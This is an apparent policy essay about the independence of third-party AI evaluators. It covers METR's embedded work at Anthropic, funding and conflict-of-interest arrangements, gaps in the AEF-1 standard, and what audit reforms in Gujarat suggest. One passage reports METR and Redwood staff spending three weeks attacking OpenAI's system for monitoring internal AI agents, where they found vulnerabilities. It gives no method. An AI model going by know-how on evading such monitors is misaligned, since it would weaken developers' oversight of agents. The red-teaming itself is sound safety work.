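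Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a different criticism of METR's disclosures. METR had filled in a checklist from AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, and answered "No" when asked whether any of its staff simultaneously worked for Anthropic or its competitors. The answer was accurate, but the question doesn't cover job offers, recent jobs or past consulting. The FDA's form for its advisers does cover work under negotiation. Readers lost nothing in this case because METR described the job talks anyway, but a less forthcoming evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning them.

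METR's general position is that it mitigates conflicts of interest "where possible" and discloses in its reports any that remain. It handled the job offer this way. Under that wording, METR decides when recusal would be too burdensome, and an organisation short of staff and time may tend to decide in its own favour.

Friendships are harder to deal with than job offers, which have a beginning and an end. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that the statement understates the problem, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The comparison is fair for partners and housemates, and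 an evaluator can realistically keep staff with those ties off a particular assessment. Applying the same rule to everyone who knows somebody at Anthropic would exclude a large part of a small field.

### Who pays an embedded evaluator

METR is funded mostly by donations, with a little income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has not accepted money from AI companies, so no developer can punish it by cancelling a contract. It also can't accept donations that employees of leading AI developers make or direct.

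Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models for developers, takes the opposite approach. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks for a fair market fee. It wants evaluation to resemble older, larger industries in which people are properly paid for their work, at least until some better arrangement exists. Four rules go with the fee:

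- Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

The ban on outcome-based pay removes the crudest incentive, but evaluators may still want another contract. In Murrie's experiment, forensic experts tended to favour the side that hired them even though they were all paid the same. The ban on other grants is useful because without it a developer could pay a modest fee for the evaluation and attach a much larger gift. Apollo's published rule on individual conflicts is stricter than METR's, since Apollo removes the person, while METR may just disclose the conflict. But Apollo's norms don't define a financial interest, so it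 is unclear whether a job offer would count.

Anthropic has tried a third arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models, test its safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but didn't exist yet.

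| | METR | Apollo Research | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the evaluation | Donors | The developer, at market rates | Anthropic |
| Other links with developers | Free tokens | No separate grants or investments | Major customer of Anthropic |
| What it could lose after a harsh report | Access | Access and future fees | Access, future fees and good relations with a supplier |

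Because of its size, Accenture can survive without Anthropic's fees more easily than a small non-profit could. Its position as a customer is harder to assess, because it has a reason to find faults in software it uses every day but also a reason not to cast doubt publicly on a tool it has adopted so widely.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they are evaluating and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial criteria, but operational independence is difficult for any embedded evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR staff working in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools.

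### Depending on the next invitation

Access dependence arises even if no money changes hands. METR's list of publications shows how often it needs a developer's cooperation. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, as well as the results of an attack on the company's internal monitoring, a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and the assessment of research speed. Anthropic could have prevented or severely limited most of this work by not sharing anything.

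The risk of losing access can influence an evaluator even if nobody threatens her. Suppose she has drafted a harsh paragraph that is probably right but that she can't fully prove. If she publishes it and the company invites someone else next time, she loses the chance to find something more important later. She can sincerely tell herself that the public is better served if she softens the paragraph and stays, and she can reason the same way about every harsh paragraph after it.

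METR acknowledged in the November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. With $71 million in commitments, it could probably buy all the computing it needs for a project like this one instead of accepting free tokens, but it can't buy access to Anthropic's internal data. Access may also affect METR's income indirectly, since donors presumably support it partly because it can see things that others can't.

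Gyges makes the strongest version of this criticism. When Amodei promised in September to give embedded evaluators ongoing access, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff to do the job. The first point is hard to dispute, and it distinguishes METR from a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't remove for writing an unwelcome report.

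Anthropic would also look bad if METR walked out and explained why, particularly just before a share sale. It has publicly committed to outside assessment, and it signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This gives METR only limited protection, because Anthropic promised to have independent evaluators, not to keep any particular one. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and in October it was in early talks with several others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Having more evaluators adds expertise and makes it more likely that someone notices a problem, but it also makes each evaluator easier to replace.

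METR's terms have improved a good deal since its first work with developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asked people not to describe METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR had run those tests under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By late 2026 it could publish its conclusions and report that the company had removed the evidence.

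### Criticism that METR has published

METR has published criticism that could embarrass Anthropic, which suggests that depending on the company for access does not strongly influence METR's judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's review, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

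Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when it summarised the results. METR also objected to the argument, because AI could speed up research substantially and dangerously before automating all of it.

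METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so since its release. If METR had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR's way of publishing this review was a safeguard. It wrote one version about the report as Anthropic first supplied it, and another that took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It released both and recommended the first. If METR had released only the second, Anthropic could have fixed the faults METR found, and the public would have seen a mild review of a better report. The review had one gap: according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR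 did not review whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

The relationship survived the criticism, and three months later METR began its eleven weeks at Anthropic. It then published another finding that was awkward for Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

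Both phrases are true of 1.97. Choosing between them is like the biologist's choice of how to summarise a score of 52%. Only somebody who had read the private version could have objected to Anthropic's wording, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators, whatever their ties. METR went further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed an early warning threshold at the time.

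Gyges wrote in September, before METR published these findings. The findings weaken the claim that METR isn't meaningfully independent, since an evaluator eager to please would probably not have pointed out the gap between the two versions two weeks before a record share sale. They don't affect the claim that METR lacks authority, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't make it do anything.

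Published criticism is still incomplete evidence, because outsiders can't see the criticism that METR considered and dropped. In both May and November, METR faulted Anthropic's reasoning or wording but accepted its conclusion that the risk was low. An evaluator that softened its findings to keep its access might produce this pattern, but so would an impartial one if Anthropic's reports were careless and the risk really was low. Finding a model too dangerous to release would test METR's independence much more.

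### OpenAI's assessors and a rival's stake

OpenAI has also opened its internal systems to outsiders. In an exercise that METR described in October 2026, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting production, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this.

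In November, OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments. One of the assessors is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, it part-owns a company that is assessing its rival from the inside. The public announcements don't indicate whether the investment gives Anthropic any control over Goodfire.

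A rival's stake could make an assessor more lenient, although most people would expect it to make the assessor harsher. Goodfire might be harsh on OpenAI to please Anthropic, which could invest more money and would benefit from a damaging report. But Goodfire is a business, and OpenAI is a valuable organisation to work with, so Goodfire also has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has some interest in a friendly relationship too, because its shares in Goodfire would probably gain value if OpenAI kept inviting Goodfire back. Goodfire might also go easy on OpenAI to avoid looking like Anthropic's agent.

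None of the three large studies of FDA advisers found that a tie to a competitor made members harsher on the sponsor's drug, so they also don't support the guess that a rival's stake makes a report harsher. The comparison with a company and its shareholder is loose, because those members were individuals with consulting fees. Still, the studies suggest that correcting for a rival's stake by assuming the report is too harsh could make matters worse.

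A separate worry is that an embedded assessor, who may see unreleased models and methods, could reveal them to a competitor. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to keep such details from other developers, even though no rival of Anthropic owns part of METR. Nothing indicates that Goodfire would pass anything on, and OpenAI may have protected itself by contract. It would help if both companies published the size of Anthropic's stake, whether it comes with a board seat or other rights to information, and what Goodfire's staff may discuss with their investors.

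Recusal is harder here than it was for METR's job candidate. METR could have taken one person off the assessment, but everyone at Goodfire works for a company Anthropic invested in. Medicine offers a partial solution. Two American heart associations, whose rules Bak-Coleman cites, treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant when they write treatment guidelines, so a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Goodfire could likewise examine OpenAI's models and report what it measures, while an assessor with no investment from Anthropic or OpenAI decides what the measurements mean for safety.

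## The AEF-1 standard, written by evaluators for evaluators

The checklist that METR filled in for its Anthropic assessment comes from AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. The research lab Transluce wrote in *AI Evaluator Forum*, its invitation to the network's public launch in San Diego, that the Forum planned to release a new standard at the event. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members: METR, SecureBio, Transluce, the research organisation RAND, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The Forum had twelve members by November 2026.

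Kalkar and colleagues cite a version of the standard dated 4 December 2025 and credit it to Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and others. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce, and Foster works on policy at METR. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also mentions that its staff contributed. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules that the public is supposed to use to judge them. Medical editors similarly wrote the ICMJE's rules, and people who do a job often know best how it goes wrong. But they also have a reason to write rules that their own staff and funders can meet.

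The Forum has pointed to three early adopters, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of them founding members. Outside the Forum, the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. The Office does have a link to the Forum, because METR provides the Office with technical assistance.

### What an evaluator has to show

An evaluator applies AEF-1 to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues describe four working conditions that it sets:

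- enough access to the system, which means at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to it and ideally a view of its internal workings
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the evaluation's scope and methods, and over how to present the results

These conditions would help the hypothetical biologist who tests a model for dangerous knowledge. If the developer gave her one afternoon and a list of permitted questions, her evaluation would fall short of the standard even if she owned no shares and worked unpaid. A rule that covered only financial ties would not address those restrictions.

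AEF-1 also has rules on control and disclosure. Under section 2.2, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the system provider (the company whose AI is under test) must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. A developer's own subsidiary would clearly fail, but ordinary fees are harder to classify. A developer that supplies 5% of an evaluator's income has little control over it, while one that supplies 80% could close it down by ending the contract, even if the contract guarantees editorial freedom.

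Section 2.4 addresses conflicts of interest through disclosure. The evaluator must clearly disclose relevant potential conflicts, including any equity that a competitor of the system provider holds in the evaluator. It must also state whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the provider or a direct competitor. On this wording, an employee of one AI company could help test a rival's model as long as the evaluator told readers. The rules on personal shareholdings seem to also cover direct equity held by a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant, but not by other relatives.

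AEF-1 is therefore stricter about interference from the company under test than about the evaluators' own ties, as one would expect from a standard written by evaluators. This priority is sensible in one respect, because a developer that controls access and editing can distort an evaluation even when the evaluators have no ties.

### The open letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with stricter terms, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want every company developing the most advanced AI models to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise and viewpoints.

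Under the signatories' terms, no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. Evaluators should also accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings, though a flat fee would be acceptable. The plan for Accenture to work inside Anthropic looks hard to reconcile with these terms, even if its fee is flat, because Accenture is also one of Anthropic's major customers.

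The letter would also let companies ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Seven weeks later, Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for a reason that might well have qualified. But the letter would have required such a reason for each redaction, and the redactions would have expired.

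Evaluators would also be able to talk directly to a company's board and have access comparable to that of its highly privileged employees. The signatories also want evaluators protected from retaliation, including lawsuits meant to punish them and the loss of funding after an unflattering report.

Several signatories, including the heads of Transluce, Meridian Labs and FAR.AI, run organisations that companies could invite if they followed this advice. They signed in a personal capacity, but requiring every company to host several evaluators would create a lot of work for evaluators. That interest is no reason to reject the terms, since most of them restrict what an evaluator may accept or what a company may hide, and readers can judge them without knowing anyone's motives.

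### Bak-Coleman's test case

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the letter in late November. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that many of the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. This was reasonable because the article hadn't discussed the standard, but it prompted a second article on 3 December about what the standard leaves out.

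Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented family. Andy and his sister Ann found an AI company, and their father invests in it. Andy gives his shares to Ann, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave away. He worries that if he writes a critical report, he will lose the job offer and won't be invited to evaluate the company again, so he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

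That is a serious weakness, though Andy would still be breaking the standard. The general duty in section 2.4 covers the job offer, the sister's shares and the father's money, because all three are plainly relevant. But Andy decides what is relevant. Researchers who submitted abstracts to medical conferences faced a similar decision and often left payments out. A specific question leaves less room for judgement.

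| Tie | AEF-1 | Comparable medical rule |
|---|---|---|
| A job or consultancy that ended last year | No specific question | The ICMJE form goes back 36 months |
| A job offer under discussion | No specific question | The FDA's form for advisers covers contracts under negotiation |
| A competitor's stake in the evaluator | Disclose | The heart associations let a panel member with a tie to a competitor discuss but not vote |
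| Shares owned by a sister | No specific question | The ICMJE's 2009 form and the FDA's form cover a spouse and children |
| Hope of another invitation | No specific question | The FDA's form doesn't cover work an adviser only hopes to get |
| A donor's shares in the company under test | No specific question | The ICMJE's 2009 form covers support for the work and the author's own ties |

Medical rules deal directly with past work, pending contracts and competitors, but they have much the same gaps as AEF-1 on siblings, hoped-for work and donors' investments. Bak-Coleman rightly argues that the Forum could have borrowed more from medicine, and complains that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI and that about a third are self-citations. The comparison between AEF-1's 19 pages and the ICMJE's single page is less fair, because much of AEF-1 is about access, time and computing, which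 a journal's conflict-of-interest policy doesn't need to cover.

### Past jobs and job offers

AEF-1's employment question includes the word "simultaneously", so even an evaluator who left the company a week before the test began can truthfully answer no. METR could also truthfully answer no, despite the job talks.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of contributors who had worked for OpenAI before helping to evaluate it. One researcher advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, received a credit in the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and received a credit in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. Both researchers describe their work for OpenAI on their own websites, and nothing suggests that it affected either report. But a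 reader shouldn't have to look up every contributor to learn about past work like this.

A look-back period would fix this with little effort. Bak-Coleman cites the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about the 48 months before submission, a year more than the ICMJE does. For a report published in December 2026, 48 months would reach back to December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Even the ICMJE's 36 months would cover the METR researcher, who announced the move in September 2025, eight months before the report.

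A rule like the ICMJE's lets authors with ties publish if they disclose them, so neither researcher would have to leave the project. This matters because many evaluators have worked for developers. The Forum could replace its employment question with one that covers employment, consulting, job offers and talks about future work over the past three years, and a team could answer it in a few lines.

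The cutoff for a look-back period is arbitrary. Someone who left a company five years ago may still own many of its shares, while someone who left last year may have sold them all, so a question about employment can't replace one about equity. A former employee who left on bad terms also has a tie worth disclosing, because a grievance can influence a report as well as loyalty can.

### Competitors, relatives and friends

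Section 2.2 bars a company from controlling the evaluator that tests it. Bak-Coleman points out that the section would still allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that tests Anthropic, and Anthropic to control one that tests OpenAI. The evaluator would only have to disclose the competitor's stake.

The text supports this criticism, but the Forum largely answered it in a later letter. The letter rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, so a rival's subsidiary couldn't serve as an embedded evaluator. It is less clear whether the letter rules out a minority investment such as Anthropic's in Goodfire, since owning some of a company's shares is different from owning the company. The letter also applies only to embedded evaluators, so the gap remains for other evaluations under AEF-1.

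To decide whether a tie to a company is relevant, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology consider whether the company's product competes with one in the guideline. A cardiologist who advises a maker of hip implants could therefore vote on a recommendation about heart valves. Under the same test, far more ties would be relevant in AI, because the leading general-purpose models compete for almost every use. Someone who consults for Google would have a relevant tie when evaluating any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

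This would make the heart associations' full rule hard to copy. If every evaluator with a tie to any large developer had to abstain from voting on conclusions, some teams might have few voters left. The Forum could reasonably keep disclosure for small ties to competitors, and it could bar competitors from controlling an evaluator with almost no downside.

Bak-Coleman's criticism about relatives is correct but harder to turn into a rule. A sister's shares can matter more than a distant spouse's, and friendships vary even more. A form that asked about every sibling, cousin, friend and former colleague would be long and intrusive, and people would probably fill it in carelessly. For ties that a form can list, the ICMJE and the FDA drew the line in roughly the same place as AEF-1.

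The FDA also screens its advisers for "appearance issues". METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a similar test. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test could cover a sister, a housemate or a job offer without a separate rule for each.

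The test's weak point is that METR's staff have to imagine what an outsider would think. The forensic experts in Murrie's experiment were sure that other people were responsible for the bias in the results, and evaluators may be just as sure that their friendships don't bias them. It would help to have someone outside the organisation apply the test, and to publish a short description of the relationship, without names, so that readers can judge for themselves.

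### The next invitation

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access influences a current evaluation. The standard is designed to describe a single project, so every answer about that project can be satisfactory even if the evaluator is worried about access to the next one.

Adan and colleagues ask more broadly whether evaluators can continue their work across successive model releases, and whether they can test a system aggressively without risking their access. They also note that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to do an evaluation. A company can turn away a critical evaluator, who then has nothing to report, and invite a friendly one who can complete the checklist with perfect answers.

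No disclosure question can fix this, because nearly every evaluator of unreleased models would answer that the company decides whether they are invited back. The FDA's advisers are in a better position because the company must give its evidence to the agency, which passes it to them. An adviser who annoys the company can still see the data on its next drug. The Forum's letter includes a request that companies not retaliate, which is a step in this direction. However, a company can always give another reason for not renewing an invitation, and the letter's specific protections concern lawsuits and funding.

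### Shares in AI companies

Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, usually because they used to work there. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise that would bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit, while Kalkar and colleagues would recuse anyone who holds such equity.

Suppose an audit team has eight members, and the best candidate to lead it and three other members own shares in the company. Under the compromise, the candidate has to sell the shares or give up the lead, while the other three stay and disclose theirs. Under the stricter rule, all four have to sell or leave, so the audit could lose half its team, perhaps including the people who know the most about how the company trains its models.

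The compromise keeps that knowledge and protects the decisions a lead normally makes, such as the audit's scope and the wording of its conclusions. It gives much less protection to specialists' decisions. If the biologist with seven arguable answers owns shares but isn't the lead, she can still grade all seven. A lead without shares might never look at those answers, or might not know enough biology to question her grades.

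The size of the holding also matters more than the job title. If an evaluator owns $2 million of a company's shares and her report lowers the price by 1%, she loses $20,000, at least five times what most of the GPT-4 testers interviewed by the *Financial Times* earned for the whole job. Someone with $10,000 of shares would lose $100. A rule based on title would bar a lead who owns $10,000 of shares but allow a grader who owns $2 million.

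The ban would make more sense if it applied to anyone with holdings above some modest amount who sets a threshold, grades borderline answers or approves the conclusion. Former employees with larger holdings could still explain how the company's systems work and suggest what to test. The heart associations make a similar distinction between discussing and voting.

Even a complete ban might exclude few domain experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a shortage of people who understand the most advanced AI systems, many of whom earned equity by building them. A university biologist or a practising physician is much less likely to hold a large stake in an AI company, and one who bought a few hundred dollars' worth of shares through a broker can sell them before starting. Anthropic's share sale in November should also make it easier for its former employees to sell their shares, once any restrictions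 end.

A ban on direct equity would still leave some financial interests in place:

- shares held through an investment fund, which hardly matter in a broad index fund but could matter a lot in a fund that specialises in AI
- shares in another company that has itself invested in the developer
- equity that comes with a job offer
- shares that the evaluator sells before the audit and plans to buy back afterwards

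Questions about funds and job offers would deal with most of these. The last would need a ban that continues for some months after the report. Evaluators can't realistically avoid every investment that rises and falls with AI, because so much of the stock market now does. An evaluator whose pension is in an index fund has a tiny interest in each company's success, as do many of the report's readers.

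### Donors who invest in AI companies

Money can also connect an evaluator to a developer when neither has paid the other. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and donate to charities, the charities fund evaluation organisations, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluation organisations. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity. Bak-Coleman's examples include the head of the evaluation organisation Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making charity.

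Bak-Coleman mapped these connections with extensive help from AI and invited readers to report mistakes. The map is evidence that the connections exist, but it can't show that a donor's investments changed an evaluator's findings. Bak-Coleman says the argument is about the structure and how it looks to the public, not about individuals' intentions.

A donor's shares in an AI developer could plausibly influence an evaluator even if nobody mentions them. The evaluator knows who pays the salaries and roughly where the money came from. A report that badly damaged the developer would make the donor poorer, and the donor or the foundation's staff will decide whether to renew the grant. Foundations also choose which organisations to create, and they may prefer people who think AI companies can be trusted under the right supervision over people who want to close them down.

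Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if oil companies' investors funded a charity that paid for inspections of oil companies, and mentions that the tobacco company Philip Morris funded a foundation for a "smoke-free world". The oil comparison is a fair test of public trust. The tobacco case is a weaker match because the company itself supplied the money. An AI investor who gives to safety research may have bought the shares long ago, own only a small part of the company, and sincerely want evaluators to find problems.

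The argument that a foundation breaks the link is also somewhat persuasive. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because an AI company can't take it back during the funded period. They treat a developer's free computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. A developer angry about a report can cut off those credits the next day. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees also distances it somewhat from developers, although Bak-Coleman's concern is mostly about investors.

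Some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and Bak-Coleman expected this to be raised in reply. The move removes much of the donor's personal gain, but the charity can still have more to give away when the shares rise. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $4 billion in one AI company, and spends 5% of its assets each year. If a damaging report cut those shares' value by a quarter, the foundation would lose $1 billion and its yearly spending would fall from $500 million to $450 million. If it cut every grant equally, an evaluator that receives $10 million a year from it would lose $1 million.

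That is a real interest, but a 25% fall is an extreme case, and even then the evaluator would still have 90% of its grant. It would lose all $10 million if the foundation did not renew. So the evaluator's dependence on one donor's goodwill is probably a greater danger than the donor's portfolio, and giving the shares to charity does not reduce that dependence. Several donors of similar size would help, unless they all hold shares in the same company or take advice from the same few people.

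Readers usually can't check any of this, because a funding statement typically names only the foundation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, for instance, thanks Good Ventures, Schmidt Sciences and the MacArthur Foundation, among others, without listing what these funders own, as is normal in academic papers. The ICMJE's form wouldn't reveal their holdings either.

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. An evaluator could easily narrow this gap by asking each donor that supplies more than, say, a tenth of its income whether the donor or its main benefactor holds a substantial stake in a company the evaluator tests, and publishing the answers. Donors who objected could give less or give elsewhere. At present, an organisation with one heavily invested patron and one with many unconnected supporters can submit identical AEF-1 checklists. Disclosure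 would let readers distinguish them, though it wouldn't make the evaluator independent of its donors.

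## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

Asking donors about their investments would tell readers more about an evaluator, but a developer could still hire only the evaluators it expected to be lenient. A structural safeguard can prevent this by having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, pay the evaluator, or both. The strongest test of such a safeguard comes from India, where four economists changed who hired and paid factories' pollution auditors.

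### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm. The firm visits in three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules give honest reporting some protection by barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and by letting the regulator withdraw the certificate of a firm that files inaccurate reports.

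*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

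For two years, the researchers and the regulator ran a different system alongside the old one. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm, and randomly chose 233 of them for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
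3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

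Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted dust at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the re-checks found 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. The new system cut that share to about 5%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, they still found higher reported pollution under the new system. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid them and somebody might check their readings, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. Murrie's experiment showed that working for one side can bias an expert, and the Gujarat experiment showed that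 changing the terms of the work can remove most of such a bias.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Accurate reports exposed them to the most serious consequences, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants.

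Duflo's team tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy pay helped on its own. Duflo's team also argues that the changes depend on one another. A better-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would do little if plants could keep hiring auditors known for leniency. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool would therefore be unlikely to achieve an 80% improvement.

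Gujarat's old system was also unusually bad, since many auditors seem to have made up their readings. Nothing suggests that AI evaluators do this, so there is probably less false reporting for better arrangements to remove.

### What a harsh report costs the evaluator

An evaluator who needs repeat work can expect to lose money by writing a harsh report. The expected loss is the fee times the drop in the chance of being rehired times the expected number of future contracts.

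Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $40,000 for each test and will commission five more. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading labs' model releases at about two months, so those five tests could be less than a year's work. The evaluator has a 90% chance of getting each contract after a mild report and a 40% chance after a harsh one. Even without a bribe or a threat, a harsh report then lowers the evaluator's expected income by $40,000 × 0.5 × 5 = $100,000, or two and a half times the fee for the current test.

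| Arrangement | Fee | Fall in the chance of rehiring | Future contracts | Cost of a harsh report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | $40,000 | 0.5 | 5 | $100,000 |
| The developer pays friendly evaluators extra | $60,000 | 0.5 | 5 | $150,000 |
| A pool pays a flat fee, but the developer still chooses | $40,000 | 0.5 | 5 | $100,000 |
| The evaluator has to leave after three tests | $40,000 | 0.5 | 2 | $40,000 |
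| An outside body assigns evaluators at random | $40,000 | 0 | 5 | $0 |

Pooled payment stops the developer from paying more for a friendly evaluator, but evaluators still have an incentive to please the developer, because those it doesn't choose get nothing from the pool.

A fixed term limits how many future contracts an evaluator can lose over a harsh report. If she must leave after three tests, she has two contracts to lose when she writes her first report and none when she writes her third. Gujarat already had a three-year limit per plant, and it clearly wasn't enough, perhaps partly because a firm known for leniency could expect work from other plants. AI has only a few leading developers, so an evaluator might also worry about what the others will think of a harsh report.

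Under random assignment, an evaluator is as likely to get the next test after a harsh report as after a mild one, so a harsh report costs the evaluator nothing, whatever the fee and the number of contracts. This holds only if the assignments really are random. If a fund's managers quietly avoided evaluators who caused trouble, and a harsh report lowered the chance of each contract by ten percentage points, the report would still cost the evaluator $20,000.

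Re-checks instead make a falsely mild report expensive. Suppose a report has a 20% chance of being re-checked, and an evaluator who is caught never works again. She would lose a 90% chance of five contracts, worth $180,000, so the expected penalty is 20% of that, or $36,000. This is less than the $100,000 an honest, harsh report would cost her, so re-checks alone wouldn't make honesty pay. Re-checks would be enough if random assignment had already removed the $100,000 loss. This is why Duflo and colleagues think the parts of their package depend on one another.

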